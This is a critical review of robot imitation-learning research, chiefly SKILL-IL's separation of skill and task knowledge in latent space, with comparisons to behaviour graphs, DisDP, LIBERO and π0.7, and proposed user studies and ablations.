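|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38% |
| VAE | 40% |
| InfoGAN | 51% |
| β-TCVAE | 62% |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 73% |

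InfoGAN is related to InfoGAIL but generates images. A β-TCVAE is a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between its latent dimensions. The semi-supervised version also received each digit's label during training, so users could select a digit, such as 7, with a button and then use the sliders to adjust how it was written.

This last latent is the one in the study most like SKILL-IL's, because it reserves one part for which digit is shown and the rest for how the digit looks. All ten students in a think-aloud session found it easier to understand than the autoencoder's latent, largely because they could choose the number. They gave similar names to many of its controls, but on average only 20% of them could name a given dimension of the autoencoder's. When asked whether they understood what many of the dimensions meant, they gave this latent an average of 3.6 out of 5, compared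 with 1.4 for the autoencoder's.

The gap between the two models may be larger than the difference in completion rates, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone in the online study who failed to rebuild at least one of seven digits. In a version with ten dimensions, 42% of participants remained for the autoencoder and 88% for the semi-supervised model, and their completion rates were 35% and 71%. If everyone excluded had rebuilt nothing, the rates for all participants would be 0.42 × 35% ≈ 15% and 0.88 × 71% ≈ 62%.

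People did better with the semi-supervised model than with the plain β-TCVAE, even though the semi-supervised model reproduced digits more accurately, which suggests it had more pictures to search through. This is evidence against the objection that some latents are easier because they can produce fewer pictures, so people find the target sooner by chance. The objection may still apply to the autoencoder, which reproduced unseen digits more accurately than the other models.

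These results support dividing a latent when one part has a simple, familiar meaning and an obvious control. But SKILL-IL's skill part is a vector with no labelled control for an action like breaking a rock, and its knowledge part has to encode a whole map. Size matters too, since the students' rating of their own understanding fell from 3.6 to 2.4 when the semi-supervised latent grew from five continuous dimensions to ten. Ross and colleagues expect that people would find tens or hundreds of sliders overwhelming, and suggest grouping them. A partition supplies two groups, but people would still need a way to make sense of each one.

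### Steering a robot without understanding it

People have also used latents to control real robots. A joystick with two axes can't directly control an arm with seven joints, so researchers have trained decoders that turn a two-number latent and the robot's current state into joint movements. In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020), ten students used such a joystick to guide an arm to a plate and then cut, stab and scoop food. The robot had learned the latent from 20 minutes of demonstrations.

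Whether the two latent axes feel natural depends on whether the network receives the arm's state. *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions* (2019) describes a simulated arm that had learned to move its hand around circles and between them. Ideally, one axis would move the hand along the circle and the other would move it across, at an angle of 90 degrees. The average angle was 27 degrees for a plain autoencoder and 34 for a VAE, but 72 and 74 when the same networks also received the arm's state. People may therefore need to know the robot's situation, as well as the latent value, to understand what the value means.

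A person can use a latent axis even if it doesn't match any action they could name. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021) explains that pushing the joystick to the right might produce a stabbing motion, but that learned axes don't always correspond to actions such as stabbing or cutting. In *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations* (2021), the learned mapping sometimes made the arm do things its users didn't want. Someone can correct such a movement by watching the arm and pushing the other way, without learning what the axis encodes. Controlling a robot well through its latent space is therefore weak evidence that a person can predict what the robot will do on its own.

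### Behaviour graphs as a rival

A person may not need a partitioned latent to work out where a policy fails. Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Graphs*, summarise many recorded runs of an ordinary policy in one diagram. A program takes the output of the policy's observation encoder at every moment, averages it over short windows, and groups similar windows into behaviours. A vision-language model captions each behaviour. Arrows connect each behaviour to the ones that followed it and to success or failure, with the weight

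w(u → v) = count(u → v) / Σ count(u → v′)

If the robot left "grasp the bowl" 40 times and went on to "drop the bowl" 10 of those times, the arrow from the first to the second has a weight of 0.25. The colour of each behaviour shows the success rate of runs that included it, and clicking on the behaviour opens the videos.

In the user study, 18 people examined 60 runs of a real robot arm on each of three tasks: setting a table, preparing a tray and cooking. They had to decide which extra demonstrations would improve the policy most. The researchers had already collected 30 demonstrations for each option and retrained the policy on them, so they knew how good each choice was. Each participant used the graph for one task and a video browser for another, then chose between the two displays for the third. The table gives averages adjusted for task, order and experience. "Regret" is the success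 rate of the best available option minus that of the option the participant chose.

| Measure | Graph | Videos | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure felt (0–100) | 38.7 | 64.8 | −26.1 (−38.4 to −14.0) |
| Effort felt (0–100) | 38.1 | 61.0 | −22.9 (−37.7 to −7.8) |
| Confidence (0–100) | 61.3 | 58.8 | +2.5 (−9.8 to +15.5) |
| Regret (percentage points) | 7.9 | 7.0 | +0.9 (−6.1 to +8.5) |

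Sixteen of the 18 chose the graph for their last task. It made the work feel easier, but there is no sign that it improved their decisions. The study could easily have missed an improvement, though. The interval for regret includes differences of several points in either direction, and on the cooking task no option was significantly better than the others, so even perfect understanding would hardly have helped there. Bauer and colleagues add that with 60 runs, a well-informed operator can reach sound conclusions from videos alone. A graph might help more with thousands of runs, because nobody has time to watch that many.

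The study provides a baseline for SKILL-IL. A partition should at least help people more than this graph does, because the graph requires no special training and works with existing VLAs such as π0.5 and OpenVLA. The graph shows what the robot did and how it turned out, but doesn't explain why the robot did it. A decoded knowledge part might help explain why, if the policy relies on that part.

### Explanations from behaviour alone

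Other methods explain a policy without using its internals. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains a decision tree to imitate an agent from its recorded behaviour. For each action, a language model turns the tests that the tree applied into an explanation. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, for example, the tree might test only for unexplored rooms even though rubble is in view, which suggests that the agent is exploring and will leave the rubble for later.

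Participants predicted the agent's next actions more accurately when they had these explanations, and found them as helpful as explanations by a human expert. Accurate prediction is better evidence of understanding than a confidence rating, because it can be checked against what the agent does. But Zhang and colleagues also observed that laypeople struggle to notice when a language model has invented a fact. The same danger applies to any system that describes a latent in words. Ahmed and colleagues use a language model to describe failures from the named features of a sparse autoencoder, but they don't list a test with people among their contributions.

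Demonstrations can also teach people how a robot behaves. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), people studied simple grid-world robots, such as a taxi that delivers packages and avoids mud, then predicted the robots' routes in new environments. Some participants also saw incorrect routes and had to correct them. The results suggest that correcting routes, together with explaining one's reasoning aloud, helps people remember a policy for longer. The best predictors reasoned backwards from the robot's choices to the rewards and penalties behind them. People can build a useful model of a robot from its behaviour, although Narayan notes that in earlier studies there seemed to be a limit to how well they understood complicated policies. A partitioned latent would be most valuable if it could help people understand policies beyond that limit.

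### A study that would decide the matter

The most useful test would ask people to predict failures on combinations of task and map left out of the policy's training. SKILL-IL's crafting world would suit this test. Researchers would train the policy without, for example, any episodes of bread-making on certain maps. Participants would first study the policy on combinations it was trained on. For each new combination, they would then see the task and starting map, estimate the probability that the robot will fail, and say where they expect it to go wrong.

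Four groups would receive different help:

| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| Videos | Recordings of the policy's earlier episodes |
| Graph | A behaviour graph of the same episodes, linked to the recordings |
| Parts | The recordings, plus the map decoded from the knowledge part and the task read from the skill part |
| Whole latent | The recordings, plus a map and a task decoded from the undivided latent of a policy trained without the partition |

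The last group is essential because a decoder and a probe can also be trained on an ordinary latent. If researchers compared decoded parts only with videos alone, they would attribute any benefit of decoding to the partition. The two policies should fail about equally often, and the researchers should train each several times from different random seeds. They should also decode the result of SKILL-IL's subtraction, since that is what reaches the policy network. A map decoded before the subtraction could show a hammer whose position the subtraction then removes.

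*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) offers a precedent for comparing an explanation with simply watching the robot. Before demonstrating a correction to a real robot arm, participants either received no context, watched the arm carry out what it had learned, or heard which feature of the task it was uncertain about. A further precaution would be to disguise the objects, as Narayan did by replacing mud with yellow squares so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. This matters in the crafting world, where anyone can guess that a robot will need the hammer to break the rock, whether or not they understand the policy.

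Scoring people's stated probabilities of failure would show whether they trust the pictures too much. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it succeeds. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the robot fails and 0.64 if it succeeds, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some episodes should have a misleading decoded map, such as one that leaves out a hammer the robot can find through its separate view of the scene. An average over all episodes could hide the harm if the pictures make people confidently wrong in these cases.

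The researchers could also check the participants' reasons. If a participant expects the robot to fail because the knowledge part records the hammer as being in the wrong corner, the researchers could rerun the episode with the correct values in that part. If the robot then succeeds, the participant had probably identified the cause. If it still fails, the explanation was at best incomplete.

Such a study would need more people than the existing ones. Suppose each participant judges 20 episodes, average accuracy is about 65%, and people's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 8 points. Detecting a 10-point difference between two groups with 80% power would take about 28 people per group, and a 5-point difference about 112. These rough figures ignore differences between episodes, but recruiting that many people is feasible. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing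 Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) recruited 150 people online, in three groups of 50, to teach a virtual robot a puzzle.

If the group with decoded parts predicted failures better than the other three, that would directly support Bian and colleagues' claim. If it did better than the group with videos but only as well as the group with the whole latent, the benefit would come from decoding, and designers could get it without partitioning the policy. If people predicted failures equally well from a behaviour graph, wanting to understand the robot would be a poor reason to retrain it.

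## Does separation help a robot recombine what it has learned?

Better performance could still justify the retraining. With m skills and n environments, a robot should need about m + n lessons if skill and knowledge are separable, and up to m × n if it has to learn each combination separately. The crafting world has five skills, so with 20 maps the robot should need about 25 lessons in the first case and up to 100 in the second.

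Suppose the number of steps in an episode is the sum of one number for the task and one for the map. If breaking a rock takes 15 steps on map 1 and 20 on map 2, and making bread takes 12 on map 1, then making bread on map 2 must take 12 + (20 − 15) = 17 steps. With m tasks and n maps, m + n − 1 well-chosen combinations are enough to work out all the others without trying them. But if a wall on map 2 blocks the way to the wheat, the task and the map interact, so the prediction fails and the robot has to practise that combination too.

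A direct test would withhold some combinations of task and map from training, then test the robot on them. Bian and colleagues don't report one. They generate the crafting world's maps at random, so nearly every test map is new to both SKILL-IL and the methods it is compared with. They also report success only at the end of training, which doesn't show how many combinations a policy needed in training. Their main comparison tests the related question of whether a policy trained on short lists of tasks can complete longer ones.

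### SKILL-IL in the crafting world

The largest gain appears in the ablation, where Bian and colleagues add components one at a time. The baseline is the full plan-vector system.

| Version | Actions that match the expert's | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan vectors | 66.4% | 65% | 69.3 |
| SKILL-IL without the current image | 64.2% | 65% | 27.0 |
| SKILL-IL | 70.6% | 84% | 19.8 |
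| SKILL-IL with the mean latent | 70.9% | 89% | 19.5 |
| SKILL-IL with the mean latent and variable loss weights | 70.6% | 94% | 17.9 |

The success rate rises from 65% to 94%, but separation can't account for all 29 points. Replacing the random sample with its mean adds 5 points and doesn't divide the latent. Varying the loss weights by type of training pair adds another 5. This is meant to sharpen the division, but it could also help by making training more stable.

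The remaining 19 points are harder to interpret. Bian and colleagues describe the version without the current image as the gated VAE structure alone, and note that it performs about as well as the baseline. But the policy that Devin and colleagues designed has a separate network for the current image. If the baseline kept that network, this result doesn't show that gating adds nothing and the separate view of the current image adds everything. SKILL-IL without that view would have matched a baseline that had extra information, which counts slightly in SKILL-IL's favour. The closest comparison would then be between the two versions that both have the view, at 65% and 84%. They still differ in the decoder, the paired episodes and the masks, and the ablation doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

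The step counts may not be comparable either. The baseline took 69.3 steps in the ablation, the same as its average in another test, where the policy received the sum of two one-task demonstrations. SKILL-IL took 53.3 steps in that test, far more than the 18 to 27 in the ablation. The matching baseline figures may be a coincidence, but the step counts in the ablation may also come from different sets of tasks.

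The main comparison is less favourable to SKILL-IL. Bian and colleagues trained both systems on 50,000 samples with one to three tasks each, then tested them on longer lists and on sums of two demonstrations:

| Test | Success, plan vectors | Success, SKILL-IL | Steps, plan vectors | Steps, SKILL-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks | 71.8% | 61.3% | 83.3 | 63.3 |
| 8 tasks | 37.3% | 37.5% | 142.8 | 132.7 |
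| 16 tasks | 22.0% | 20.0% | 295.8 | 277.8 |
| 1 + 1 tasks | 73.0% | 80.0% | 69.3 | 53.3 |
| 2 + 2 tasks | 58.0% | 55.0% | 270.2 | 103.1 |
| 4 + 4 tasks | 20.0% | 26.3% | 379.8 | 198.1 |

Each system has the higher success rate in three of the six tests, and their averages are almost identical, at 47.0% for plan vectors and 46.7% for SKILL-IL. Bian and colleagues emphasise the last row, where SKILL-IL's 26.3% is about 30% higher in relative terms than the 20.0% for plan vectors. That difference could easily be noise. All six of SKILL-IL's success rates match a whole number of successes out of 80, after rounding. If each rate does come from 80 episodes, the standard error of the 26.3% is about 5 percentage points.

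Variation between training runs adds more uncertainty. When Devin and colleagues trained their own system three times, its success on the 4 + 4 test averaged 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points. That average is higher than SKILL-IL's result, but they trained on lists of up to four tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. It's also unclear whether one SKILL-IL "sample" includes the two companion episodes that share its map or its tasks. If it does, SKILL-IL learned from more episodes than the baseline.

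SKILL-IL took fewer steps in every test, which is more consistent evidence of a benefit. However, the published table gives no episode length where a policy never succeeded, which suggests that the averages count only successful episodes. If so, a policy can look faster because it fails at the long episodes. Suppose half of 100 episodes need 50 steps and half need 100. A policy that completes them all averages 75 steps, while one that completes all the short episodes and 20 of the long ones averages about 64, even though it is no faster on any episode. This could explain part of the difference on four tasks, where SKILL-IL succeeded less often. It is a less plausible explanation for the 4 + 4 test, where SKILL-IL succeeded more often and took about half as many steps.

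### Navigation and the claim of 30%

In the second environment, the robot has to reach a random point on a map built from real rooms. SKILL-IL succeeded 98.0% of the time, compared with 94.6% for an earlier system. According to the abstract, SKILL-IL beat the previous best success rate by 30% in both environments. That is impossible for navigation, since even a perfect robot would improve on 94.6% by only 5.7% in relative terms. The figure may refer to speed, because Bian and colleagues report that the robot was 20% to 30% more efficient. In the crafting world, the 30% figure fits the ablation or the 4 + 4 test, but not the comparison as a whole.

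The earlier navigation system also saw something different. It worked from the robot's camera view, whereas SKILL-IL received the complete map and a demonstration, so the 3.4-point gain may come from better information. And the 98% belongs to the most successful of four versions:

| Version | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Equal parts | 90% | 14.8 |
| Equal parts, variable loss weights | 96% | 13.1 |
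| Larger knowledge part | 98% | 13.3 |
| Larger skill part | 84% | 11.5 |

Bian and colleagues see a trade-off here, in which knowledge of the environment helps the robot reach its target and skill helps it get there quickly. Failures at distant targets could again explain some of the lower step count for the version with the larger skill part, but probably not all of it. If that version differed from the one with equal parts only by failing at 6 more episodes in every 100, those 6 would have had to average about 62 steps each to produce the difference in step count. The trade-off may therefore be real, although the evidence for it is thin if each version was trained only once.

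Navigation is also a poor test of whether separation reduces the number of lessons a robot needs. If reaching a point on a map counts as one skill (m = 1), learning the skill and the n environments separately takes n + 1 lessons instead of n.

Finally, Bian and colleagues ran the policy on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The robot mapped its surroundings, and the program converted the map into the format used in training and marked the target and the robot's position. The policy then chose one of four directions, the robot drove a fixed distance, and the process repeated. The robot reached its target in several places without further training, and it corrected for wheel-measurement errors that were absent from the simulation. This shows that the policy can work outside the simulator, but any competent policy that checks its position before each move will correct some drift. Bian and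 colleagues give no success rate and no comparison with a policy that has an undivided latent.

### Freezing the skills

A stricter way to test whether skills are reusable is to forbid the robot from changing them. Hao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Abstracting Robot Manipulation Skills via Mixture-of-Experts Diffusion Policies*, did this with a two-armed robot in simulation. Their policy builds each action from a small set of movement directions:

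a = B(g ⊙ z)

The columns of B are perpendicular directions, one for each skill. The vector z gives the distance to move in each direction, g gives the weight of each skill, and ⊙ multiplies z and g entry by entry. If the first direction moves the left arm and the second moves the right, z = (5, 5) and g = (0.8, 0.2) produce the action (4, 1). A network called the router chooses the weights based on the robot's current state.

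After training a policy on six tasks, Hao and colleagues froze its skills and adjusted only the router, using ten demonstrations for each of two new tasks that reused arm movements from the original six. The policy succeeded 15% of the time at picking up fries with the right hand and putting them in a skillet, and 44% of the time at putting a bottle in a cabinet drawer. Another policy that also divides its computation among experts, but doesn't make their directions perpendicular, succeeded 11% and 38% of the time.

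The robot did recombine frozen skills, though not reliably. With 100 episodes per task, the average difference of 5 points is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 4, so it is weak evidence that separating skill from task knowledge more cleanly helped. The results were better on four other new tasks, when every network could adapt to ten demonstrations. This policy succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 31% for a rival with learned skill codes and 13% for an ordinary diffusion policy, which produces actions by removing noise.

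These skills depend on the environment, because the directions in B change with the robot's state, which includes what it observes. The experiment therefore tests whether the robot can combine movements to perform new tasks, not whether it can combine a skill with knowledge of a place.

### Separating what the cameras share

A robot can also benefit from separating things other than skill and task knowledge. *DisDP* (2025) divides each camera's latent into a shared vector, for information that other cameras also capture, and a private vector, for information that only that camera captures. If the left camera fails, the robot loses that camera's private information, but the other cameras should still supply the shared information.

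Training adds two losses to the usual diffusion policy loss. A contrastive loss makes shared vectors from different cameras similar if they come from the same moment and different if they don't. It also makes each camera's private vectors similar across moments and different from those of other cameras. The private part of this loss alone would be lowest if each private vector only identified its camera, so any other useful detail must be kept because it improves the robot's actions.

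The second loss is (v · u)², which is zero when v and u are perpendicular. Minimizing it pushes the vectors toward being perpendicular, but they can still encode the same information. For example, if h is the hammer's position, then v = (h, 0) and u = (0, h) are perpendicular for every h, and both reveal where the hammer is.

The researchers tested the method on ten tasks from The Colosseum, a simulated benchmark, with four cameras, three random seeds and 25 attempts per task. They added noise to some cameras or removed their images entirely, which they had not done in training:

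| Affected cameras | Noise, ordinary policy | Noise, DisDP | Loss, ordinary policy | Loss, DisDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 90% | 71% | 90% |
| Left | 0% | 57% | 7% | 44% |
| Right | 29% | 50% | 20% | 63% |
| Wrist | 1% | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Front | 25% | 28% | 4% | 6% |
| Left and right | 0% | 38% | 3% | 20% |
| Right and wrist | 0% | 17% | 7% | 19% |

The gains are large when a side camera fails but almost disappear when the front camera does, presumably because it captures things that no other camera does. A simpler remedy, which hides cameras at random during training, did worse than DisDP in most conditions and reduced success to 44% even when every camera worked. It beat DisDP only when the right and wrist cameras were both noisy, at 19% to 17%.

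On LIBERO, which has only two cameras, DisDP also beat the ordinary policy when both cameras worked. But with the main camera removed, it completed 0.4% of the tasks in one group, while the ordinary policy completed 8.4%. The researchers acknowledge that separation helps less when there are fewer overlapping views.

DisDP was also tested in The Colosseum with changes to colours, textures, lighting and camera positions that it had not trained on. It performed better overall than the ordinary policy, but changes to the camera position, table texture or lighting still caused large drops in performance. On a drawer-opening task, the network apparently still attended to the table.

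DisDP also leads when all the cameras work, so its other gains are hard to attribute to separation. It has extra encoders, and its contrastive loss gives them extra training, so it may simply be a better policy. Researchers could test this by keeping the same encoders and setting the weights of both separation losses to zero, but *DisDP* doesn't include such a run. Even if separation caused the gains, that would be little evidence about separating skill from task knowledge, because every camera's shared vector can contain both.

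### What LIBERO can and can't show

*LIBERO* (2023) looks better suited to the question, because it is built around the same psychological distinction as SKILL-IL, between declarative and procedural knowledge. It introduced 130 robot tasks for studying lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another. The tasks test how well a robot transfers each kind of knowledge and mixtures of the two.

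*Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) gives the example of a robot that once knew how to put juice in a fridge but later fails. It may have forgotten where the juice or the fridge is, which is declarative knowledge, or how to grasp the juice or open the fridge, which is procedural knowledge. A success rate doesn't distinguish between these causes, so LIBERO varies different things in different groups of tasks. According to *Chain of World* (2026), the robot in LIBERO-Spatial must identify a bowl by its location and place it. LIBERO-Object changes the object to pick up, while LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects fixed and changes what to do with them. LIBERO-Long mixes all of these in ten longer tasks.

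The groups are useful for diagnosis, but high scores on them don't show that a robot can recombine what it has learned. A policy tested on a task it was trained on, with only a slightly different starting position, can succeed by remembering what to do in that scene. Grant and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT needed no instruction when the scene made the goal obvious.

Tests that change the scene are more revealing. On the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, π0.5 failed most of the time when the objects were in new positions. The policy had learned the movements and could see the objects, but it often couldn't adapt the movements to the new arrangement. Separating skill from knowledge should prevent this kind of failure, but nobody seems to have applied SKILL-IL's method to a VLA, so we don't know whether it would work there. More varied demonstrations might also be enough, without any separation.

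The original experiments in *LIBERO* also give some reason for caution about specialised designs. Fine-tuning the same network on each new task gave better transfer to later tasks than the existing lifelong-learning methods did, and no type of visual encoder was best at every kind of transfer.

### Recombination without a skill part

Physical Intelligence, the US company that developed π0.5, puts the structure into the prompt rather than the policy. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy of about 5 billion parameters with no part reserved for skill or knowledge. Besides the overall task, a prompt can include the next step in words, such as "open the fridge door", and pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. It can also include the speed and quality of the episode and whether the robot is making a mistake. Training randomly omits some of these components,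 so the policy learns to work with whatever it receives.

These labels let the policy learn from clumsy demonstrations and failures without imitating them, because an operator can later ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, adding data of lower average quality made the policy worse without the quality labels and better with them. This is good evidence for telling a policy how someone performed a task as well as which task it was, but the labels are inputs, so it doesn't support labelling the latent space.

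The pictures of the near future also fill part of the role that SKILL-IL gives its latent. A separate image model generates them from the current scene and the instruction, and the policy must find movements that lead from one picture to the next. A person can see from such a picture what the robot is being asked to achieve, without a probe or a part decoder.

Ai and colleagues claim that π0.7 can combine skills in ways that weren't in its training data. They tested it on instructions with three to six steps, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, and report that it did much better than π0.5 and π0.6. π0.7 also folded T-shirts with a two-armed robot, although its training data included no folding by that type of robot. The Decoder reports an 80% success rate for the folding, which the company behind π0.7 says matches that of skilled human operators on their first attempts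 with the same robot.

The most disputed example involves an air fryer. π0.7 failed when told only to load a sweet potato into it, but succeeded when a person coached it through the steps. The company had found only two episodes in its own data of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. But the DROID video The Decoder looked at shows a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the supposedly new task.

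Physical Intelligence replies that those episodes were quite different from what its own robot had to do. It concedes that nobody can be certain which tasks are new in such a large collection, and argues that remixing familiar pieces is what it means by compositional generalisation. That definition is reasonable, but the example is still weak evidence, because the robot may have had very little to recombine if the training data already contain a near match. The coach also supplied the sequence of steps, so the robot only had to carry out each one.

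Ai and colleagues ran a more convincing test with π0.7. In the training data, robots cleared tables by putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers asked π0.7 to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, having collected data only for moving food from the fridge to the microwave. The objects and places were familiar, but the pairings were known to go against the data, so copying the usual behaviour would fail. π0.7 did significantly better than the earlier models on both tasks. However, these tests recombine objects with destinations and don't withhold particular skills from particular environments.

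A policy can therefore recombine some of what it has learned without a labelled skill part. But the case for separation is partly that it reduces how much experience a robot needs. π0.7 learned from data from many kinds of robot, human videos and the web, and a policy with separate parts might reach the same ability with less data. No experiment has compared the two on equal data.

### Gradients that stop at the language model

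π0.7 does use one technique that resembles SKILL-IL's masks. The company had described it in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Developers usually build a VLA by adding an untrained action expert to a finished vision-language model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, explains that training the two together can damage what the vision-language model knows and slow down learning. Early on, the action expert's errors are large and say little about how the older network should change.

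Knowledge insulation lets the action expert read the vision-language model's activations but blocks the corrections that would flow back. Suppose the vision-language model computes k = θx, the action expert computes a = wk, and the loss is (a − 5)². With x = 1, θ = 2 and w = 3, the action is 6 and the loss is 1. Ordinary training uses the gradients

∂L/∂w = 2(a − 5)k = 4  and  ∂L/∂θ = 2(a − 5)wx = 6

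With insulation, the first gradient is still 4, but the second becomes 0. The action is 6 either way. *FineART* (2026), which uses the technique for a two-armed robot, derives the same result for the attention layers that connect the two networks.

Knowledge insulation protects general knowledge, such as what a fridge looks like. It doesn't create a knowledge part in SKILL-IL's sense, which would hold specifics such as where the fridge stands in a particular kitchen. The block is also the same for every training example, whereas SKILL-IL changes its mask according to what two episodes share.

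With knowledge insulation, the vision-language model still contains information about actions. Developers train it to predict simplified, discrete versions of the robot's actions so that its activations contain enough information for the action expert to use. The success of knowledge insulation would therefore show that controlling gradients can protect useful abilities during training, but not that separating skill from knowledge helps a robot recombine them.

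### An ablation that would isolate separation

SKILL-IL's crafting world could provide the missing comparison, because a simulator can record which combinations a policy has seen. Researchers could save 20 maps, each with the tools and materials for six tasks, giving 120 combinations of task and map. They would train on some of these and test on the rest, with every task and every map appearing in training. The minimum, m + n − 1, is 25 here, so training sets of 30, 60 and 90 combinations would show whether a policy needs close to the minimum or most of the grid.

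Five versions of the policy would separate the components that SKILL-IL introduced together:

| Version | Decoder | Reconstruction target | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan vectors | No | None | None |
| Decoder only | Yes | The same episode | None |
| Pairs only | Yes | An episode with the same map or tasks | None |
| Random masks | Yes | An episode with the same map or tasks | On a randomly chosen part |
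| Matching masks | Yes | An episode with the same map or tasks | On the part the episodes don't share |

All five versions should receive the current image and use the same latent size, episodes and rule for sampling the latent. The loss weights should be the same for every type of pair. The version with random masks matters because masking also limits how much each example can change the network, which might improve performance by itself. Only the last version directs each type of pair to its own part.

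The relevant comparison is the gap between success rates on familiar and withheld combinations. If the policy with random masks succeeded on 90% of familiar combinations and 60% of withheld ones, and matching masks raised these rates to 92% and 80%, the gap would shrink from 30 points to 12, which would be good evidence that separation helps recombination. If matching masks raised them to 96% and 66% instead, the gap would still be 30 points, so the policy would be better overall but no better at recombining.

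If the gap varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, detecting a 10-point difference with 80% power would take about 11 runs per version, which is feasible for networks this small. If matching masks did reduce the gap, swapping parts between episodes would then show whether the policy was using each part as labelled.
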